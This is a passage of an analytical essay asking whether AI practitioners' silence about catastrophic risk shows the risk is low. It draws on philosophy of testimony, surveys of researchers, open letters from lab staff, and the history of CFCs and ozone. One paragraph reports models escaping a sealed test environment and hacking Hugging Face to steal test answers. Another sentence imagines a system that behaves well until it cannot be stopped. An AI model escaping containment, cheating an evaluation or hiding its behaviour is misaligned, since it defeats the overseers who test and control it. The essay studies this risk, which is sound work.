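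Joshi, drawing on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, points out that stigma discourages people from looking for contrary evidence as well as from sharing it. If challenging Newton had hurt physicists' careers, fewer people would have tried, and the lack of objections would have shown little about whether Newton was right.

Joshi makes an exception for experts. If a small study seems to link a vaccine to autism, and specialists know that careful reviews of all the studies find no link, some pressure on people not to spread the study may leave the public better informed. But this works only if the specialists are free to share what they know. Joshi imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who criticise the economy disappear. An outsider who finds no errors in the surviving economists' charts would still be foolish to believe them. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to Utopia's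 meteorologists and chemists, because the regime doesn't care what they find. Whether outsiders can rely on experts therefore depends on whether those experts suffer for bad methods or for unwelcome conclusions, which Joshi admits is hard to tell outside the extreme cases.

The possibility that people are holding back evidence under pressure weakens the argument from practitioner silence more than it weakens Joshi's own examples. In the dam example, each engineer has two solid reasons to think the dam is safe, and still has them after learning that colleagues may be holding something back. Someone who thinks AI is safe only because practitioners are quiet has little reason left if pressure could explain the quiet. A person who was persuaded by a reasoned denial such as Etzioni's is better placed, because they still have the reasons it gave.

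### Levy's reply

The philosopher Neil Levy defends the opposite view, that laypeople may often trust experts without seeing them answer objections. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) replies to a later argument of Joshi's, published in the journal *Analysis* in 2025. According to Levy, Joshi argued that laypeople are entitled to trust experts only if they see experts respond to objections, including bad ones, because laypeople can't tell good objections from bad and an unanswered one might, for all they know, be good.

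Levy first answers that this argument proves too much. People who can't judge objections can't judge replies either. If unanswered objections destroyed their grounds for trust, answered ones would too, because the answers might only seem convincing.

Levy then adapts Goldberg's conditional to objections. When laypeople come across a video attacking some scientific finding, they may think: if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now. They are entitled to think so if they justifiably believe three things:

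1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have done so.
3. If expert opinion had changed as a result, they would have heard.

Levy argues that the first two come with any justified belief that the experts are reliable, since experts who ignored serious objections, or didn't update on them, wouldn't be reliable. The third also depends on the media, and it holds only for some changes of opinion. Levy gives the example of a video claiming that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than 2.5 to 4. Levy couldn't dismiss the video because the news hadn't reported the revision, since newspapers wouldn't report one so small. The same goes for a video that redates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, a subject too obscure for most editors. People can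 rely on coverage for the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy, which is where Levy thinks they most need it.

Levy concedes that people can believe they have coverage and be wrong, either about the experts or about how news travels. Someone who uses the principle to dismiss objections may be unable to tell whether they are dismissing bad objections to good science or good objections to bad science. On some theories of justification, the mistaken person may still be justified if the failure is local and the system is otherwise reliable, but they don't have knowledge on any theory. Levy finds this uncomfortable but thinks we have to live with it, since everybody depends on experts, and experts depend on other experts.

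Levy and Joshi disagree less than they seem to. Levy thinks coverage could survive some censorship of public debate, provided that experts have still heard the objections and weighed them. Joshi's worry applies when the pressure falls on the experts themselves, and in that case Levy's first two conditions may not be met. They still differ on how much a hearer's own doubts matter. Levy thinks coverage depends on whether the experts and the media are in fact reliable, while Joshi thinks that merely being unsure whether one's evidence is representative is already a reason to be less confident.

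### When the experts disagree

Levy's principle works best where experts broadly agree and an outsider objects. On AI risk, the objectors include some of the most eminent researchers, so the principle can be used to support either side. A reader could argue that if the arguments for catastrophic risk were any good, the sceptical researchers would have accepted them by now, or that if the arguments against it were any good, worried researchers such as Bengio and Russell would have accepted those. These inferences lead to opposite conclusions, so at least one must be wrong, and the principle provides no way to tell which.

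Levy's three conditions are not equally plausible. The third is plausible for large shifts in opinion. If nearly all AI researchers came to think that catastrophe was likely, newspapers would report it. But if the typical researcher's estimate rose from 2% to 6%, that might get as little notice as the change in climate sensitivity, even though tripling the chance of extinction could well change what a government should do.

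Bengio's long inattention to the risk is a counterexample to the first condition. One of the most accomplished people in the field had left a serious objection unaddressed, and an outsider would have had no way of knowing. Others were addressing it, so the condition may hold for the field as a whole. But it clearly doesn't hold for practitioners individually, and the argument from silence relies on how many of them are silent.

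As for the second condition, some experts have changed their minds and others have not. That could mean the case for danger is good and some researchers are slow to accept it, or that it is bad and some have been persuaded anyway.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, give a Bayesian justification for the idea that, under certain conditions, the absence of any argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. The sceptic can't appeal to missing arguments instead of missing warnings, though, because Bostrom and others have explained at length how AI might cause a catastrophe. The sceptic has to show that these explanations fail, which practitioners' silence can't do.

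Joshi's defeater applies in both directions. Frontier-lab staff may have reasons to keep worries to themselves, but researchers in a circle where everyone is alarmed may be just as reluctant to say that they find the arguments weak. Joshi has a version of the marble example in which the red marbles are heavy but contain iron filings, and a magnetic field pulls them upwards. If the magnet exactly offsets their extra weight, the sample is fair again. If nobody knows how strong the magnet is, the right response is to be less sure what is in the jar, not to assume that it is mostly red. Similarly, learning that practitioners are under pressure is a reason to trust their silence less, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

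Coverage does support some more modest beliefs. If an AI system already in wide use were plainly about to cause a catastrophe, many people in different companies and countries would be in a position to notice, they would have strong reason to speak up, and journalists would listen. A member of the public who has heard no such warning can reasonably infer that no such catastrophe is imminent, but that is a much narrower claim than that the technology as a whole carries little risk.

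### Inside an epistemic bubble

Levy's concession matters more for people whose sources all resemble one another. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen uses Goldberg's terms to define an epistemic bubble as a network that has inadequate coverage because it leaves out relevant voices. The omission need not be intentional. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. That person would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art, but might not hear that their country was sliding into fascism. The coverage is bad even though each professor is trustworthy, because good coverage is a property of the whole network.

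People in a bubble easily meet Goldberg's silence condition, since the people who would have told them aren't there. They can't easily distinguish this from good coverage, and agreement among the people they do hear from makes it harder. Nguyen describes assembling a group of trusted advisers on food, chosen because they already believe in the Paleo diet, and then being impressed that they unanimously recommend it. A software developer whose friends all build ordinary business applications can sincerely report that nobody who works with AI is worried. Someone who gets their news from AI safety forums can say just as sincerely that they have never seen a good argument for calm, and that they would have heard one by now if it existed.

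The reasoning also tends to end conversations. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby 2021) treats coverage as a way of closing an argument with very little exchange between the two sides, which makes it useful for dismissing surprising claims. People don't have time to investigate every rumour of a celebrity's death, for example. But the first report of a real danger is also surprising, and its listeners won't have heard of the danger before. A listener who answers the first researcher to speak up with "if that were true, I would have heard by now" is using the earlier silence to reject the report that should have ended it.

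Nguyen thinks bubbles are fairly fragile, since seeing the missing evidence can be enough to burst them. The business developer could read Russell and Bengio, and the forum reader could read Etzioni. Nguyen distinguishes bubbles from echo chambers, whose members have already learned to distrust outsiders. Someone who has decided that every worried researcher is advertising a product, or that every calm one is protecting a salary, can read both sides and become more certain.

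## Whether AI practitioners are in fact silent

The argument from silence assumes that practitioners do not warn of catastrophic AI risk. Whether that is true depends on which practitioners are counted and how they are asked. Concern is prompted when a survey names the risk, for example by asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction. It is unprompted when practitioners raise the risk themselves, either in answer to an open question or in public. For about a decade, AI researchers have expressed a good deal of prompted concern and much less unprompted concern.

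### What researchers write in a blank box

The best evidence on unprompted concern is in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the online archive arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and 4,260 gave usable answers in June and July 2024. Just over three-quarters worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in companies or the public sector. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote a response.

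The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. Malicious use of AI was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, gave an answer that the team labelled existential risk. Karanam, the main coder, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

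The 3.4% is probably an undercount, because four other categories cover related fears: alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One of the safety answers was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, "is approaching but we are not ready". The five categories total 12%, which is an upper limit for fears of AI itself getting out of control, because one answer could count in several categories and some people who wrote about alignment may have had everyday errors in mind. So at least 88% of these researchers named something else as their biggest worry.

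But only 1.4% of them wrote that nothing about AI worried them. Still, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or roughly matched its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected of the technology. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of that half named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype. Some of the silence therefore comes from researchers who doubt that very capable AI is coming, as Etzioni did in 2016, rather than from researchers who expect it and have judged it safe.

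Karanam reports that the 3% figure was about the same in industry as in universities. But "industry" here means any company whose staff publish on AI, and frontier labs are only a small part of that. The answers are also old for the field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the team collected them before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

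### What they answer when a survey names extinction

The surveys that Katja Grace runs for the research group AI Impacts are the main source on the concern practitioners express when asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025.

| | O'Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
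|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | October 2023 |
| Whom they invited | 99,516 authors of papers on arXiv | About 20,000 authors of papers at six leading AI venues |
| Who took part | 4,260 usable answers (4%) | 2,778 people (15%) |
| Question | What one thing most worries you about AI? | How probable are extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction? |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median answer 5%, mean 9% |

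Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The mean was higher than the median because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

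Each person also got one of three more direct questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

The two surveys measure different things, a top worry and a probability, so they need not contradict each other, though readers often treat them as if they do. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is almost certain to flood the internet with lies. If asked to name only one worry, that researcher may name the lies, because they are already here and the researcher knows someone who is working on the problem.

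Grace's survey found the same pattern. Her team asked about half the respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh, ranked by how many people chose "extreme". If Grace had asked for a single top worry, she would probably have got an answer much like the UCL team's, even though her respondents' median estimate for an outcome like extinction was 5%.

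The list also shows that worries about misuse and catastrophe can overlap. In Grace's survey, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make things such as engineered viruses warranted substantial or extreme concern. A UCL respondent with that fear would have been counted under "malicious use", even if they were imagining a pandemic that killed billions.

The UCL figure is a fair guide to what an outsider is likely to hear when chatting to a researcher about AI. Grace's figure comes closer to what researchers believe. The argument from silence assumes that researchers say little about catastrophe because they think it very unlikely, and a median of 5% doesn't fit that assumption unless one regards a 5% chance of human extinction as small.

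Researchers can also sound dismissive while holding such a view. When Grace and colleagues asked how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A journalist who calls one of these researchers may hear a complaint about science-fiction fears and never ask for a probability.

### The dispute over the 5%

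When the 2023 survey results first came out, in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and he objected in particular to having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which some researchers don't believe. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

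The UCL team argues, more basically, that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. It also notes that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk. Backers of effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing that risk, have funded AI Impacts. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

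Another worry is that alarmed researchers were more likely to fill in the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page. If extinction questions had put sceptics off, more of them would probably have quit when they reached one.

Her best evidence is that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Campaigners can't have produced that figure, but many of these estimates are first impressions, which matters for whether researchers would recognise a danger.

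Dietterich is right that the question everyone answered assumes that very capable machines will exist. But the three direct questions about extinction don't assume this, and their medians were no lower.

Two of those three questions also produced inconsistent answers. One group gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and its median was 5%. Another group gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the wording must have affected the answers. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because people favour round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second.

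Wording can matter far more than this. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public estimated AI extinction risk to be nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents meant a tiny fraction of 1% when they wrote 5%, because those who had thought most about the subject, and were most likely to have compared it with other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the others. Her reply is reasonable, but policy should not depend on the difference between 5% and 2%.

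Other surveys have produced lower but nonzero figures. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, according to a summary by Grace and colleagues. In 2022, 36% of researchers who had published at language technology conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting study from the same year, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, who have an unusually good record at prediction, gave 0.38%.

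About 2,700 people answered the question on extremely bad outcomes, and 58% of them, or nearly 1,600, gave a probability of at least 5%. In the worst case for response bias, every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero. That assumption is far too harsh, but even then the worried group would make up about 8% of everyone invited, so the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried is false. Refuting that claim is one of two uses Grace sees for the survey, and the other is informing decisions that have to rest on guesses about the future anyway.

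Grace's survey is the stronger of the two by the usual standards of sampling. She paid people to take part, compared respondents with non-respondents where she could, and got a response rate more than three times as high. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They also warn that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be typical. Their survey's clear advantage is that it did not suggest ideas to respondents.

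Neither survey covers the past two years. Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts listed the results as "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a forecasting question listed by Mantic (2024) still planned to use those results to settle the question once they were published. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions differ, so this comparison can't measure how far opinion has moved, but it suggests more unease than in 2023.

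### People who work on the risk

Estimates are much higher among people who work on catastrophic risk professionally. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

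These figures don't represent practitioners in general, because people who think the risk is negligible don't usually devote a career to it or get invited to such a meeting. The organisers warned readers about this. Some attendees also said that they put most of their probability on disempowerment and much less on extinction. The survey does show that people who specialise in the danger are not silent about it, so an outsider who hears no warnings from them has missed what they are saying.

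### What researchers put in their papers

Researchers mostly communicate through papers, where they used to be almost completely silent about catastrophic risk. In a study published in 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analyzed 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 15% connected the project to some need in society and 1% discussed any potential harm.

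This number is weak evidence of what the writers believed. A typical paper describes a method and reports how well it works, and reviewers do not expect it to discuss catastrophic risks. The papers also came from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before NeurIPS began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work. If researchers also left out bias and surveillance, which many of them worry about, then leaving out extinction shows only that papers are a poor place to look for warnings. In the terms of the library and timetable experiments, a research paper is closer to a newspaper than to a timetable, because nobody expects it to list every hazard.

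### The statements of 2023 and 2026

For most of the field's history, public warnings came from individuals, such as the researchers on Alexander's list. Then, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, TIME noted, the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed an open letter two months earlier that called for a six-month pause in AI development.

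Leaders of the field spoke publicly about the risk in the 2023 statement, but they signed only a sentence about priorities, which committed them to no action and gave no probability. The public could also learn little from it about the views of the thousands of employees below them. Later petitions don't show what those employees think either. According to CAIS, a call for a ban on superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures, but the signatories included religious leaders and politicians, so the total doesn't show how many practitioners signed.

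"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is more informative because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as a recruiter and several people in sales.

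The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that society might need extra time, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

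The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They also did not mention extinction or give any odds, so the statement does not show that 1,324 people predict catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is quite small could still sign because it is sensible to have a way to slow down.

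In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the statement's vagueness was deliberate and justified, because fewer people would have signed a plainer one. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as sharply as experts disagree about AI, the bridge would be closed at once. Individual signatories' comments varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies were in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

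Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough count of the employees who had signed by that evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 4% had signed across the three companies, with 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. That 96% had not signed is weak evidence that they disagreed, since people may not have seen the statement, may dislike petitions or may have wanted stronger wording. The statement had also been public for a day, and the totals include staff of every kind.

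Signing carried less risk than most forms of dissent, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's language. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names for whatever reason.

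Four days earlier, Microsoft and others had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 235 companies that signed it warned that concentrating AI in a few closed systems creates its own risks. Willison lists Nvidia and Amazon among them, and OpenAI as a later addition. So practitioners and their employers were publicly warning about quite different dangers.

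More personal warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" while at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Days later Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that news outlets around the world covered the remark within days.

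The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), arguing that readers need not worry about humanity disappearing within five years and complaining that a focus on such scenarios had made matters worse. But he credited Coxon with revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, and thought Coxon had worked there long enough to know what views were common. Marcus disputes these insiders' view of the risk but accepts that they are worried.

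### Whether people speak because of the hazard or the news

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared one week later. If employees spoke up because of this news, the timing of their warning reflects the incident more than how large the danger had been all along.

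The break-in can't be the whole explanation. According to Axios, Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, after disclosing that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The July signatories wrote about automated research and did not mention the break-in. But the break-in must have contributed. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and Wildeford read the statement as close to "a call for help".

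Engineers who watch a model escape from its test environment gain evidence about how well they can contain such models, and it would be odd if they kept quiet. But the weakness that let the model out existed before the model used it. An outsider who found the engineers' silence reassuring during that time was relying on people who had not yet discovered the weakness.

Grace's surveys are a second reason to think that public speech doesn't closely follow private belief. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Yet 2023 was the year of the CAIS statement, when warnings of extinction that had mostly appeared on blogs reached front pages. Published researchers had not become more frightened, as far as these surveys show, but millions of people were using ChatGPT, released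 in November 2022, and well-known people had begun to talk about the risk. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the signatories and the survey respondents were mostly different people and because answers rounded to 5% can hide small shifts in the median. But it suggests that the quiet of 2016 to 2022 was a poor measure of what researchers believed.

If practitioners tend to wait for an incident before they speak, their silence is informative only about hazards that produce minor incidents first, such as models that regularly misbehave in small ways. A system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop would produce no early incidents, so practitioners would be as silent about it beforehand as they would be about a safe system.

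### Who is quiet, and since when

People who specialise in catastrophic AI risk were never silent about it. The heads of the leading labs had spoken publicly about it by May 2023, and a visible part of their staff did so in July 2026. The evidence to weigh from these groups is now a rather cautiously worded warning.

The premise that practitioners are silent still holds for most of the others, if it means that they don't raise catastrophic risk unprompted. When the UCL team surveyed published researchers in 2024, nearly nine in ten had something else foremost in mind, and most lab employees have signed no public statement about the risk. If the premise is about what researchers believe, it has been doubtful since at least 2016, when Grace first surveyed them and the typical respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a one in 20 chance.

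Many of the people with the closest view of the most capable AI systems have spoken about the risk, though that doesn't make them right. The argument that silence is evidence of low risk therefore rests mainly on university researchers, engineers outside the frontier labs, and lab staff who have not said what they think. Most people in these groups have seen less of those systems.

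## Silence because nobody looked: CFCs and the ozone layer

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether practitioners who raise no alarm have examined a hazard. Manufacturers once put these gases in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. For more than forty years, the chemists and engineers who worked with CFCs gave no warning that the gases might damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Then two newcomers to atmospheric chemistry asked where the gases ended up, and within about a year they concluded that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

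### The dangers that people tested

Thomas Midgley, an inventor at General Motors, developed CFCs to make refrigerators safer. According to Invention & Technology, Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne tested each candidate compound for boiling point, flammability and toxicity. They found one, later called Freon, that neither burned nor poisoned people. According to Multinational Monitor (1990), Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling a CFC and blowing out a candle with it.

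Sayers, Yant and colleagues also studied the gas for the US Bureau of Mines, in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* (1930), because refrigerators and air conditioning were about to expose the public to it. Midgley suggested the study, and Robert Kehoe, a doctor who had also vouched for leaded petrol, helped plan it. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, put guinea pigs into a chamber in groups of 12 and removed three at a time, after five minutes, half an hour, one hour and two hours, to check them for harm. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* explains that the testers chose short, heavy exposures because a householder, a repairman or a firefighter might encounter one.

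These tests were sensible, but a guinea pig in a chamber can't show what a gas does 30 kilometres up, decades after it escapes. Anyone who asked in 1960 whether experts had checked the safety of CFCs would have been told, truthfully, that they had. Because people had tested for poisoning, the field's silence about it was some evidence that CFCs weren't poisonous. But the silence about ozone was almost no evidence of safety, because a warning could be no more likely than someone having looked, and the chance of that was close to zero.

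Meanwhile, releases of the two main CFCs grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year by the early 1970s, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

### Near misses

Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, traces the discovery to James Lovelock, an independent British scientist who had built an extremely sensitive detector for trace gases. Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland, and then in every sample from a voyage to Antarctica in 1971. The atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as factories had ever made, so hardly anything could be removing it.

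Lovelock was not looking for a hazard. *The Ozone Layer* (2001), a philosophical study of the episode, recounts that he suggested using the gases to trace where a parcel of air had come from. In his 1973 paper on the voyage, he saw no danger in them.

Some people in industry came closer. In *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons*, an internal memo at the chemical company 3M, Bryce (1971) considered a Dr Libby's thesis that the gases had "no natural sink", meaning that nothing in nature removed them. Bryce calculated that a year's production, mixed into the lowest mile of air, would come to about one part in three billion. Bryce also correctly expected strong ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere to strip chlorine from the molecules, but mentioned ozone only as something that would help to break down the remains, and didn't ask what the chlorine would do to it.

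In a 1976 talk, *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, Richard Ward of Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, said that between 1970 and 1974 the industry paid for studies of how the gases affected the environment. Researchers in California found that CFCs neither caused smog nor broke down in it, and one in Montreal showed that very energetic ultraviolet light could split them. By early 1974 the industry therefore expected CFCs to release chlorine atoms in the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres up that holds most of the ozone. It also expected the chlorine to end up harmlessly in the oceans. "The environmental impact appeared negligible," Ward recalled.

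For about forty years nobody seems to have asked where CFCs went. Several people then did ask, so "nobody looked" is slightly too simple, but they stopped one chemical reaction short of finding the danger. In *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, Rowland and Molina (2001) mention other groups of scientists who had decided there was nothing to worry about because the gases were stable, breathable and present only in parts per trillion. An outsider who learned in 1973 that the industry was funding environmental research would have had a better reason to feel reassured than anyone had in 1960, but would still have been wrong.

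### How CFCs destroy ozone

In January 1972, Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements at a meeting. The next year he added a study of CFC-11 to his yearly research proposal, and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, chose it from several projects. Rowland had long worked with radioactive tracers, but neither he nor Molina had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

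They began with the ordinary ways in which gases leave the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and most of the rest react with oxidising agents in the air. CFCs are transparent, insoluble and unreactive, so they escape all of these. That left a much slower route:

1. CFC molecules drift upwards until, at about 25 to 30 kilometres, they are above most of the oxygen and ozone that had shielded them from energetic ultraviolet light.
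2. The light knocks off a chlorine atom: CCl₃F + light → CCl₂F + Cl.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last step releases the chlorine atom, which can then attack another ozone molecule. Each round destroys one ozone molecule and uses up an oxygen atom that might have formed another. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total. Industry was then releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

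This is why the low concentrations were not reassuring. A few parts per trillion is a negligible dose of a nearly harmless gas, but a catalyst isn't used up by the reaction it drives, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. The damage would also be slow to stop. Rowland and Molina calculated that an average molecule of CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years, and one of CFC-12, the other main CFC, 75 to 150 years.

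Other people already knew most of the relevant facts. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the chlorine reactions some months earlier, but they were thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. The industry's researchers knew that CFCs could release chlorine, but not what the chlorine would do next. Like the engineers in Joshi's dam example, each group knew something the other needed, but here the facts could go uncombined without anyone being under pressure.

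### The chemists' warning and the manufacturers' answer

*Nature* published Rowland and Molina's paper in June 1974. It drew little response until September, when they spoke at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC releases. Congress held hearings that December. By October 1975 several other groups had run their own calculations, and *Physics Today* reported that the results agreed within a factor of about two. Some predicted that about 7% or more of the world's ozone would eventually be lost if releases continued at the 1972 rate. Balloon flights in 1975 found CFC-11 concentrations falling with altitude much as Rowland and Molina had calculated.

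The two chemists also reported evidence against their own case. In 1976 they realised that chlorine nitrate, a compound they had treated as unimportant, might survive long enough in the stratosphere to matter. The news disrupted the calculations and delayed a report by the US National Academy of Sciences by about six months. Two Academy volumes came out that year, and Rowland summed up one as "yes" and the other as "but".

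By then, silence from atmospheric chemists would have been evidence, because many of them were looking for mistakes in the theory and had shown that they would publish any they found. They could even test for processes that nobody had thought of. If an unknown process were removing CFCs from the lower atmosphere, the air would hold less of them than expected from the amount released. By 1995, comparisons of measured and released amounts gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, both within the original ranges. This was good evidence that the theory had not left out an important process.

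CFC manufacturers gave no such warning, but they did discuss the theory publicly. Raymond McCarthy of Du Pont told Congress that it was "purely speculative with no concrete evidence having been developed to support it", according to Multinational Monitor. In June 1975 the company advertised in the New York Times that it would stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard. Weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company.

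Ward's talk was more measured. It estimated that waiting until 1978 for better research would destroy at most an extra 0.5% of the world's ozone. The share due to American spray cans was just over 0.1%, about the difference a person would experience by moving eight miles towards the equator. *Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmosphere* (Orfeo and Harnish, 1977) gave the view of another manufacturer, Allied Chemical, that the calculated amounts of chlorine compounds in the stratosphere did not match observations well. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) pointed out that measurements of total ozone showed slight increases.

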